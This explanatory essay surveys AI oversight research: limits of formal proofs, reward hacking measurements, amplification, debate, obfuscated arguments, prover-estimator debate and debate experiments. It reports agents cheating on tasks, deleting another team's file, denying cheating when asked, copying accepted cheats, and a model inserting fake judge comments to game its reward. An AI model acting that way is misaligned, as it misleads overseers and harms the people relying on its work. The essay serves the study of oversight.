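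OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main theorems, and the post's author suspects that OpenAI published before finishing some of the formalizations. Still, a reader who knew only that paper 194 came with working Lean code could easily conclude that a computer had checked the conjecture.

Reading the formal statement would prevent this misunderstanding, but some statements are very hard to read. The AI company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite groups. The statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions from an AI-generated library. The Xena author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases on the list. The author thought the strongest evidence for the statement was that Axiom's system had proved it.

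The proof is evidence that the definitions are correct, but it rules out only some mistakes. If a definition left out a group that belongs on the list, the theorem would be false and no proof would pass. If a definition also covered groups that don't belong, the theorem might be easier to prove but mean less. The Riemann hypothesis was a safer case because people had written and vetted its definitions before Claude used them.

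### Passing the test without doing the task

Outside mathematics, people rarely manage to write down everything they want. A developer usually gives an AI agent an instruction and perhaps a few tests, and the agent may satisfy both without doing what she meant. This is called reward hacking, and the AI security company Gray Swan began publishing measurements of it in December 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the seven models with the lowest rates all came from those two companies. The results for five of the 20 models show how wide the range is:

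| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a forbidden boundary and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. A supervisor who checked the free space would have measured it correctly and still missed the problem, like the data centre operators who checked only cost and temperature.

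She could ask the agent whether it cheated, but she shouldn't rely on the answer. When the UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

Cheating also spreads between agents that can see one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. The effect carried over to new problems. With no teammates' work in view, the cheating rate was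 70% among agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the earlier problem, compared with 32% among those whose earlier record had been empty.

Vaid's results suggest that developers should both mark cheats as rejected and remove them from shared records. Developers could also follow Freivalds and choose some tests only after the work is finished. An agent can't tailor its work to a test that hasn't been chosen yet, though it may still do damage that nobody thinks to test for.

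### Learning from outcomes

People make progress on many questions that have no formal statement and no obvious tests. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, suggests looking at how scientists do this. They have repeatedly discovered truths that nobody knew beforehand, so nobody could have checked their work against known answers. They succeeded partly because some ideas solve real problems or correctly predict the results of experiments, and others don't.

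An outcome is not grounded if the supervisor knows about it only from the AI's own report. AI agents doing research have also gamed their scores.

Outcomes can also take years to arrive. Hubinger thinks markets offer a way around this delay, because investors fund ideas before anyone knows whether they will work, and lose money if they don't. In an AI version, developers would train some models to forecast outcomes and reward others for ideas that change the forecasts. Suppose the forecasters give a new battery material a 20% chance of passing a laboratory test, and another model's argument raises their forecast to 60%. That model gets its reward immediately. If the material later fails the test, the forecasters are penalized, and training makes them less likely to raise their forecasts in response to similar arguments. This works only if people carry out enough of the tests.

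Hubinger is more sceptical of peer review. Researchers who work to please reviewers can produce impressive results that nobody can replicate, and an AI trained on a reviewer's approval faces similar pressure. He gives more credit to people who care about a problem, work on it in good faith for a long time and share what they find.

Philosophy is a difficult case for this comparison. Hubinger says that it can progress without experiments, and one critic replied that outcomes and markets don't seem to apply to it. Without peer review, only good-faith work over a long time remains. An AI could do such work only if it were already trustworthy and good at philosophy, and a supervisor who can't judge philosophy would struggle to tell whether it was. The critic also worried that training on checkable tasks speeds up mathematics and programming more than alignment research, which involves more philosophical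 questions.

A few outcomes may help more than this suggests. If AI systems are rewarded only for one another's approval, they can settle on a shared mistake as easily as on the truth. Another participant in the discussion conjectured that even a small number of testable claims would break up agreement on a mistake, but had not yet tried this. It would presumably work best where the untestable claims are closely tied to testable ones, as in a theory of battery chemistry. A theory of what people owe to future generations has very few such ties.

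## How do amplification and debate build on small human judgments?

Many questions can't be stated formally for a machine to check, and have no outcome that arrives in time to be useful. But a person who can't answer such a question may still be able to answer small parts of it. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn. She doesn't have time to read every study, but she can read one paragraph of a study and say whether the students in it took caffeine for at least six weeks.

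Amplification and debate, two methods that OpenAI researchers proposed in 2018, try to turn small judgments like this into reliable answers to large questions. Both assume that a large question can be split repeatedly into smaller ones until a person can answer those that remain. *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* calls this assumption the factored cognition hypothesis.

The splitting produces a tree, with the original question at the top and the small questions, called leaves, at the bottom. If every question splits into three, ten levels of splitting produce 3¹⁰ = 59,049 leaves. At fifteen minutes a leaf, one person working full-time would need more than seven years to answer them all, and would still have to combine the answers.

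### Amplification

Amplification spreads this work over many rounds of training. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe a loop involving a human expert, H, and a model, X:

1. H receives a question and splits it into subquestions.
2. Copies of X answer the subquestions.
3. H combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
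4. X learns to give that final answer directly, without the subquestions.

The loop then starts again with the improved X. Christiano and colleagues write Amplifyᴴ(X) for the team of H and the copies of X. The method works only if this team is somewhat better than X alone, because X learns by imitating the team.

At first X answers at random, so the team is no better than H alone, and X learns to answer only the leaves. When H gets a question one level up, copies of X can answer its three parts. She combines their answers, and X learns that level too. In the ideal case, X can answer the question at the top after ten such steps, although H has never done more than split one question or combine three answers. X then behaves roughly like an enormous team of copies of H, though it may reach its answers in a completely different way.

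Christiano and colleagues train another model to imitate how H splits questions and combines answers, and this model, rather than H, produces most of the training data.

They tested the loop on five toy problems, with a simple program in place of the human. In one, a fixed rule moved 64 items around, and X had to predict where an item would be after up to 64 moves. A natural way to split this question is to ask where the item will be after half the moves, and then where the remaining moves will take it. X learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of splitting and combining, while the other model needed tens of millions of correct answers.

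Because a program did the splitting, the experiments don't show whether people can split real questions well. If H can't split questions at some level of difficulty, X may stop improving there. Mistakes can also build up. If X gets one leaf in a thousand wrong, about 59 leaves below the top question are wrong, and H will never see most of them.

### Debate

In debate, the AI systems split up the question. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game in which two AI debaters receive a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which debater gave the most useful true information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to point out the other's mistakes.

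One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice says that there are 26 primes between 1 and 100. There are 25, but she has also counted 91, which looks prime but isn't. The judge doesn't want to test a hundred numbers, so Alice has to split her count into 15 primes up to 50 and 11 above. If her total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong. Bob disputes the 11, Alice splits that count in turn, and they continue until a single number is left.

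| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Correct count |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 25 |
| 51–100 | 11 | 10 |
| 76–100 | 5 | 4 |
| 89–100 | 3 | 2 |
| 89–94 | 2 | 1 |
| 89–91 | 2 | 1 |
| 91 | 1 | 0 |

The judge checks six small sums, divides 91 by 7 and gets 13, so Bob wins. If Alice had counted the primes up to a billion, the debate would have needed only about 30 splits.

In the tree with 59,049 leaves, Bob picks one of three branches ten times and the judge sees one leaf. If exactly one leaf is false, a random check has a 1 in 59,049 chance of finding it, but a debater who knows where it is can lead the judge to it. Her verdict on one leaf can count as evidence about all the others because Bob was free to attack any part of Alice's argument. If the part he chose is sound, the rest probably is too, though this reasoning fails if Bob is a poor debater.

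*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a less tidy example from programming. One AI writes a large change to a program, and a second says that a particular function returns the wrong value. The first AI defends the function step by step, and the dispute narrows to how a software library behaves. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the company runs a different version. The judge can now look up the version number. She doesn't have to understand the program, and neither AI's account affects what she finds.

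Developers would train a model by having it debate copies of itself many times and rewarding the winner. People would judge some of the debates, and a model trained on their verdicts would judge the rest. Irving and colleagues base the proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, honest answers win most often and the model learns to give them. After training, it can answer questions without a debate.

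They support the claim with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computing different problems require. Suppose a fast program replaces the human judge. Alone, it can solve only fairly easy problems, a class called P. If an AI proposes solutions for the program to check, they can solve problems in a larger class called NP. Debate extends this to PSPACE, which contains every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it takes exponentially long. One such problem is perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns. But this result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, which no real AI system has.

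### The computation behind the protocol

Theorists describe the full tree as a computation, M, which is a set of instructions, such as a plan for reviewing research on caffeine. Some of its steps require a person to answer a small question. They treat the person as an oracle, H, meaning that M can use H's answer in a single step but has no access to how H produced it. M(H) is the answer M would produce if H answered every question. For the example tree, this means asking H about all 59,049 leaves and combining the results. Debate is supposed to reach the same answer by asking H about only one leaf.

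In the discussion under *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Geoffrey Irving uses this picture to split the safety of debate and amplification into two questions. The first is whether the full computation would be safe to rely on, even if slightly disturbed. The second is whether training produces a model that matches that computation, allowing for such disturbances.

If people share a bias in how they judge the leaves, M(H) may be wrong even if they spend years answering every question, and a perfect shortcut would reach the same wrong answer sooner. Even if M(H) is right, a model trained by debate may not match it, perhaps because the debaters never learned to find each other's mistakes.

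*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) addresses the second part and drops the assumption of unlimited computing power. In its simplest protocol, Alice writes out every step of M, including her predictions of what H would say. Bob names one step he thinks is wrong. The judge looks only at that step and asks H at most one question. If M takes T steps, the honest debater needs only a little more than T steps of work to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of questions for H doesn't grow with T.

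People don't always agree, so another version of the protocol uses probabilities. Alice might predict that 75% of raters would find a clear flaw in a caffeine study. If Bob objects, raters examine the study, and Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to 75%. This version works well only if M is not too sensitive to H. If the probability of each human answer changes by at most one percentage point, the probability of M's final answer should change by less than K points, for some small number K.

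The number of human judgments still doesn't grow with the length of M, but it does grow with the square of K. With the constants in the published protocol and K = 1, the judge would need about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. Those constants make the proof work and don't indicate how many ratings a practical version would need. A hundred raters are plenty to tell 75% from 50%.

The protocol needs two debaters because the main theorems about interactive proofs with a single prover assume a precisely defined computation. They fail for computations that query a black box (an "oracle"), such as human judgment. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) nevertheless develops efficient single-prover protocols for computations that query an oracle.

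A more practical difficulty is that Alice has to write out the entire argument in steps that a person could judge. A trained model may solve a problem in a million steps of its own, each of which would take another million to justify to a person, so the full argument would have a trillion steps. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers a shortcut in which Alice writes out only her own million steps, Bob disputes one, and she expands that one for the judge. This reduces the total to two million steps, but Bob may not know which step to dispute.

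### Obfuscated arguments

Bob could find the mistake about 91 because he could count the primes in each range himself. Now suppose Alice and Bob discuss a number x, which is the product of two primes, each hundreds of digits long. A standard test quickly shows that x is not prime, but no known method would find its factors in a reasonable time.

Alice claims that x is prime anyway. She divides the smaller numbers into three ranges and says of each that it contains no factor of x. Bob knows that at least one of these statements is false, but neither he nor Alice can tell which. However often she splits the ranges, he can only guess. If he guesses wrong, the judge checks a true statement and Alice wins.

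Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*. They ran into it in 2020 while testing debate with people playing the AI systems. Barnes told AI safety podcast host Daniel Filan that people who knew physics debated physics problems in front of judges who knew very little about physics. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they studied.

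The method is fairly general. The dishonest debater picks a statement that would probably be true if her answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong. The statement has to sound like something an honest debater would say and support her answer if the judge accepts it. She then defends it with other statements chosen in the same way. If her answer is wrong, some of the statements will be false, but she can't reveal which ones because she doesn't know.

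A judge who checks one step of an obfuscated argument almost always finds that it is true, as it would be in an honest argument. If one leaf in 59,049 is false and Bob has to guess where it is, Alice loses only one debate in 59,049, so training would reward her for lying.

The judge can't simply reject long and complicated arguments, because honest arguments can be long and complicated too. Barnes and Christiano show two honest arguments about physics that each had about 30 steps when less than half of the tree was complete. The debaters' largest disagreement about any leaf was whether it was almost certain or only 96% likely. To side with the honest debater, a judge would often have had to be at least 99% sure, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much precision to expect from a person, even on a small question.

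They concluded that debate was reliable only when an argument is small enough for the debaters to find any flaw, or robust enough to survive a few flaws. They thought the same problem might limit amplification.

### Estimating instead of finding

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues introduced in 2025, changes Bob's role. Alice, the prover, still splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, now states how likely each subclaim is to be true instead of choosing one to attack. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether his estimate is too high or too low.

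Suppose Alice's claim needs all three of its subclaims to be true, but one is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob says that exactly one is false and gives each a 2/3 chance of being true. Alice picks a subclaim and says that his estimate is too low. If the judge finds the subclaim true, Alice gains 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. If the judge finds it false, she loses 2/3. Since she can't tell which is which, she picks a true one two times out of three, and on average she gains nothing:

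2/3 × 1/3 − 1/3 × 2/3 = 0

Claiming that the estimate is too high also gains her nothing on average. Bob can defend himself without finding the flaw, as long as he is honest about how uncertain he is.

In a longer debate, Alice can also gain by predicting how Bob's estimate for a claim will differ from what his estimates for its parts imply. These rewards grow from round to round. If Alice is telling the truth and Bob starts by denying it, eventually he must change his story or the judge will contradict him. Alice then gains more than she has lost so far.

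Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that under certain assumptions an honest Alice can guarantee herself a minimum payoff. They also prove that for any Alice, honest or not, there is a Bob with comparable computing power who limits her average payoff roughly in proportion to how often she is right. This limit applies to averages, so the judge can still pick the wrong winner in a particular debate. The proof also shows only that such a Bob exists, because the procedure it uses to build him requires the correct answers and so can't be run in practice.

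The most demanding assumption is stability, which means that a small change in the probabilities of the subclaims has only a small effect on the conclusion. Suppose each of the three subclaims has a 1% chance of being false. If the conclusion needs all three, it can fail up to 3% of the time. If any two are enough, it fails only when at least two are false, which can happen at most 1.5% of the time.

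The difference multiplies at each level of the tree. With ten levels, getting a useful training signal takes on the order of 3¹⁰ (59,049) debates if every claim needs all three of its parts, but on the order of 1.5¹⁰ (about 58) if any two parts are enough.

Alice needs only one stable argument for a true answer, but if she has none, the protocol rejects the answer. The protocol is therefore safe to use on unstable arguments but not useful for them. Mathematical proofs are unstable because a single false step ruins a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove their mathematical subclaims in Lean and leave the less precise ones to debate.

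Even a stable argument helps only if Alice can correctly answer every subclaim in it. Bob must also know roughly what she knows. Irving says this should hold if they are similar models and Bob can see Alice's reasoning or context, but not if she is a much stronger model. Finally, each claim can have only a few parts, because the amount of computation Bob needs includes a factor of 8 for every part. These factors multiply to 512 for three parts and more than a billion for ten.

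An early version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the revised paper of July 2026 has a new definition.

Barnes was impressed by the technical work, but didn't think it solved the examples in her original post or showed much about how serious the problem is in practice. The arguments in those examples depended on many steps at once, so requiring stability would rule them out. In her view, obfuscation had always threatened usefulness more than safety, since a judge could stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. It is harder to accept the honest arguments that look the same. She thought honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with several independent lines of evidence, which would have made their arguments more stable. A judge would then need a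 way to tell whether the evidence was independent.

### What a developer would have to show

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2025) describes what one would look like for a system trained by debate. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (2025), Pfau presents the approach as a middle way between testing alone, which can't cover every situation, and a full proof that a model is safe, which seems out of reach.

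The sketch imagines an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by inventing results. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection for perhaps twelve hours, does what would take a person one or two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. To call this arrangement safe, the developer would have to defend four claims:

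- Training has taught the agent to debate about as well as possible.
- An agent that debates this well gives correct answers in all but a small share of cases.
- Further training during use keeps that share small.
- The remaining errors are too few to cause unacceptable harm.

Nobody can directly compare the agent's answers with the truth, so Buhl and colleagues compare them with M(H). For this to work, M(H) has to be right, and debate has to give nearly the same answers as M(H), which requires a solution to the obfuscated arguments problem.

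M(H) could be wrong because of the way a debate divides up a question. A researcher's sense of which experiment is worth running may come from seeing thousands of experiments, and she may have no chain of small steps that would justify it. A false claim can also have a convincing chain. For example, Alice could use "effective" to mean one thing in one branch and something else in another. Each leaf would be true, and a judge who sees only one leaf would not notice the switch. Some forms of debate help expose such inconsistencies by letting Bob question a separate copy of Alice that can't see how the debate has gone, but prover-estimator debate does not include this.

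M(H) could also be wrong because the human answers are wrong. The sketch therefore assumes "good human input", meaning that the judges reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions they have to decide. A model that imitates people would do most of the judging, so it must not add serious errors. Random mistakes should average out during training, but systematic errors would not. Buhl and colleagues expect the assumption of good human input to be one of the hardest to support. Developers could compare people's judgments with known answers in mathematics, but people who judge mathematics well may misjudge other subjects.

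The developer would also need evidence that training had produced good debaters. A model might deliberately avoid a strong counterargument so that training never reinforces it, and nobody yet has a reliable way to rule this out. Training could also fail in ordinary ways. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a small language model with a version of prover-estimator debate, and it did not settle into honest play. Buhl and colleagues say that their own argument "is not strong with current techniques".

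### Why not ask people directly?

One critic of the sketch asked why anyone would need debate if human input is good, since developers could then train the system on people's judgments of its answers.

The sketch gives two replies. First, people can often evaluate a flaw they would not have found. Someone reading a list of 26 supposed primes could easily miss 91, but could check it in a few seconds once Bob pointed to it. Second, the judge sees only one subclaim, which saves a great deal of time, and small questions are probably easier to judge than the whole answer. Good human input on the leaves is therefore a much weaker assumption than good human input on the question at the top.

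These replies explain why debate could extend good judgment to more questions, but they don't justify assuming that people judge the leaves well. The debaters decide where a debate ends, and a dishonest debater will look for leaves that people get wrong.

The judge in a debate is a weaker supervisor in almost every way. She can't answer the original question, and she may be unable to follow the whole argument or find its mistakes. In amplification the human must also know how to split a question, but she still can't answer most of the questions that the trained model eventually can. Her contribution is grounded only if she can judge her own small part without relying on the system's opinion of it. For example, when she combines answers from copies of X, she can judge whether they support a conclusion, but she has to trust the answers themselves.

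Amplification and debate both try to build a supervisor stronger than the system it supervises, without requiring its human part to become more capable. Amplifyᴴ(X) has to outperform X, or X has nothing to learn from it. In debate, the judge and Bob together should catch mistakes in Alice's work that the judge would have missed alone.

Irving and colleagues compare the judge to an amateur watching two professionals play Go. She can't evaluate their moves, but she can count the score at the end, and the winner of even one game is probably the better player. The comparison also shows that the judge depends on the players to catch each other's mistakes, since a bad move that the opponent never notices won't show up in the score.

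## Does debate help weaker judges in practice?

Researchers test debate on questions whose answers they know, so they can count how often the judge is right. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one person or AI argues for an answer and nobody argues back.

So far, debate has made up for a weaker judge's lack of information more reliably than for a lack of ability. Some judges in these experiments could answer the question if they saw the right page of a document, while others have seen everything the debaters have but still can't tell whether an answer is correct.

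### Judges who could not see the text

Much of the early work used QuALITY, a set of hard questions about long passages. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues tried debates of one or two turns, with people as debaters and judges. These debates did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy, according to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026).

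Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had more success with debate in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Most of their 19 participants belonged to New York University's debate team. Two debaters read a science fiction story of about 28,000 characters, which the judge never saw, and defended opposing answers to a question about it, one right and one wrong. In each turn a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation. The judge decided when to end the debate. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter than the consultancies.

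The debating software highlighted words that matched the story exactly, and these verified quotations are grounded input. If a debater quotes a character who says "I poisoned him", he can mislead the judge about what the line means, but not about whether it is in the story. He also chooses which lines she sees, so his opponent may need to quote the next line, in which everybody laughs, because it suggests the character was joking. A lone consultant would leave that line out. Michael and colleagues attributed 52% of the errors in consultancy to consultants who obscured the relevant evidence. In 46% of the errors in debate, the honest debater had missed an important argument or quotation, which should happen less often as debaters improve.

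When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate did no better than consultancy. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from AI debaters, again with a text hidden from the judge. In a survey afterwards, 13 of the 16 human judges who replied said they relied mostly on quotations.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a model to win debates, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Training a model to argue alone, as a consultant, brought no such gain. They had also trained a new judge. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael explains that the AI judge in an earlier experiment believed the consultant about 90% of the time, which would make almost any alternative to consultancy look good.

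A judge who already has the whole text doesn't need a debater to find the right line. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and others tested weaker model judges who could see everything the debaters saw. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that debate helped these judges little compared with answering directly, and could even reduce accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters.

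### When the judge can see everything

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) looked more closely at judges who lack ability. It tested five pairings of a stronger debating model with a weaker judge from the same family. It used 976 competitive programming problems for three of the pairings, where a solution is right if it passes a set of hidden tests. For the other two, it used 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer a rule from a few example grids and produce the next grid exactly.

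In this debate format, one copy of the debating model, the proposer, writes a solution. Another copy, the critic, reads it and says whether it agrees and why. The two then exchange two rounds of speeches, and the judge decides whether the solution is right. The critic is free to agree, and both can win if the solution is right.

The baseline for debate is open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own solution without a critic. In earlier studies, consultants had to argue for a wrong answer half the time, which can make consultancy look worse than it is.

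The judge's score is a measure called macro-F1. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right and a judge accepts all 100. It is right 70% of the time, although it has checked nothing. F1 is calculated separately for the right and the wrong solutions:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

If a judge accepts all 100 solutions, 70 right and 30 wrong, its F1 for the right solutions is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN) = 140/170, or 0.82. Here TP is the 70 right solutions it accepts, FP is the 30 wrong ones it accepts, and FN is the number of right ones it rejects, which is 0. Its F1 for the wrong solutions is 0 because it rejects none of them. Macro-F1 is the average of the two, 0.41. A judge that accepted 65 of the 70 right solutions and rejected 20 of the 30 wrong ones would score 0.81.

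| Debater / judge | Task | Solved alone (debater / judge) | Macro-F1 in consultancy | Macro-F1 in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% / 12.5% | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% / 28.8% | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7% / 65.2% | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7% / 59.0% | 0.777 | 0.791 |
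| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2% / 52.0% | 0.741 | 0.739 |

Debate raised the score by 14 to 16 points for the Gemini, Opus and larger Qwen pairings. It made no detectable difference for the other two, though the experiment could have missed a gain of 3 to 5 points. The gain also depends on the judge's instructions. With a simpler prompt, the larger Qwen pairing gained only 7 points, mainly because its judge did better in consultancy.

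Most of the improvement came from rejecting more wrong solutions. With the Gemini judge, for example, the share of all verdicts that accepted a wrong solution fell from 18.3% to 8.3%. The three judges rejected roughly as many right solutions as before. Accepting fewer wrong solutions is useful for training, because a judge that accepts a wrong solution rewards the model for bad work.

Michael worried that macro-F1 might favour debate simply because judges agree with the proposer less often in debates. In the discussion of a June 2026 update, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (*When does debate help a weak judge?*) calculated that this explains only about one point of the larger Qwen pairing's 14-point gain. Plain accuracy also rose, by about 11 points for each puzzle pairing and 8 for the larger Qwen pairing.

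### When a critic helps

Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims.

A more capable debating model is not necessarily a better critic. In every pairing, the debater solved more problems than the judge and was better at checking solutions than at producing them. But the gpt-oss critic was slightly worse at recognizing correct solutions than its judge was when the judge read only the solution. The critic in the smaller Qwen pairing was better than its judge by less than one point, so neither judge had much to learn from its critic.

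Elasky and colleagues also replaced the judge in the larger Qwen pairing with a copy of the debating model. The consultancy score rose from 0.692 to 0.805, while the debate score barely changed. Debate's advantage fell from 14 points to about 3 because the better judge could find most of the flaws without help.

The researchers had Claude Opus review transcripts for signs that judges had checked the critic's claims themselves. Among correct verdicts, the three successful judges did so at least 91% of the time in full debates. The gpt-oss judge did so 82% of the time in consultancy but only 31% in debate. For the smallest Qwen judge, the rate fell from 67% in consultancy to 53% in debate. No person has yet checked a sample of these labels, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the drop for gpt-oss is too large for a few mislabelled transcripts to explain.

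One programming problem gives two numbers, n and s, and asks for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The proposer's program accepted totals as low as n. Without a transcript, the Qwen judge tried the examples in the problem statement and one trivial case, and accepted the program. In the debate, the critic argued that the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. The judge then tried a tree with three nodes, whose subtree sizes must add up to at least 3 + 1 + 1 = 5. The judge rejected the program because it would have accepted a total of 3.

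The gpt-oss judge had a similar opportunity in another problem, where the correct answer for n = 0 was 1 but the program printed 4. The critic pointed out that the program failed for n = 0 but misstated its output. The judge incorrectly replied that the program had a special rule for zero, and accepted the solution with 99% confidence.

### Checking or copying?

Judges can also agree with a critic too readily. In the successful pairings, the judge's score came within three points of the critic's. Elasky and colleagues found that the larger Qwen judge's recall, roughly the share of cases it got right, was 88% when the critic was right and 47% when the critic was wrong. Critics tend to make mistakes on harder questions, which explains some of this drop. But the researchers suspect that the judge was largely accepting the critic's verdict without checking it, although it had been told to verify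 the solution itself.

This is hard to reconcile with the high rates of checking. Perhaps the judge does go through a calculation, but usually one the critic chose. If so, a developer could get much the same result by using the critic as the judge. A judge that mostly copies the critic would also offer little protection against a deceptive critic.

The experiment didn't test that danger, because the critic had no incentive to mislead. Michael objected that the format sounded more like "a scaffolded grader" (a grader with some extra help) than adversarial debate. Elasky and colleagues agreed that it isn't adversarial and plan to train models on both cooperative and competitive versions.

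The June update added mathematics problems, on which debate again beat consultancy for the larger Qwen and gpt-oss pairings. But the gpt-oss judge did no better in debate (0.746) than when it saw only the solution (0.750). Hearing the proposer's defence in consultancy lowered its score to 0.682, and adding the critic in debate only restored it. On the puzzles and programming problems, however, the successful pairings did much better in debate than with the solution alone.

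These are five pairings of models, on tasks with answers that a computer can check. Even on such tasks, the answer key may be wrong. In earlier experiments on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, judges accepted supposedly wrong code 90% of the time with debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution. Many of the tests were wrong. One task said to count both the first and last dates, which makes ten days from January 1 to January 10, but its test required nine. The researchers reviewed all 1,140 tasks and flagged problems with 646.

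### Rebuttals and training

The critic's opening statement provided nearly all the benefit in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues. In the successful pairings, judges who also saw the later speeches gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. These critics could usually name a specific flaw at once, whereas in the theory of debate, a long exchange narrows the dispute to something small enough to check.

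Rebuttals may be more useful when a model is learning to win the judge's approval. *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Arcadia Alignment, 2026) imitated such training by having a model write many solutions and selecting those that a weaker judge rated highly. When the judge saw only the solutions, stronger selection made the chosen programs more convincing but less often correct, as in the earlier example of a supervisor comparing thousands of answers. Adding a critic prevented this, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming and puzzles but lowered it on proofs in Lean. Selecting the most effective critiques as well made no measurable difference, though the main experiments covered only 28 questions.

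Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini model on competition mathematics, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to insert fake judge comments into its solutions, and by 60% of the way through training nearly all of them contained such comments. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Training a critic alongside the model largely prevented this. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. The improvement in peak accuracy was small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

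A rebuttal made no difference with the standard judge, but it helped when the judge was weakened by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The rebuttal brought the weakened judge's accuracy almost back to the level the standard judge reached with a critic alone.

The critic can exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at great length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but left less room to explain a subtle error.

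The weakest judges may do better when AIs collaborate than when they debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI consultants worked through their disagreements step by step. With the weakest judge, this did 6.3% better than debate, but with two stronger judges it did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. A collaborative discussion is easier to follow than a debate, but if both consultants make the same mistake, the judge may never hear about it.

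### People as judges

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged factual claims before and after hearing from GPT-4o, which had reference sources to cite. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancies, in which a single AI argued for one answer. When people began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, only 49% kept their answer. Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15 points for people with mainstream views and 5 for sceptics, though the 5-point difference could be due to chance.

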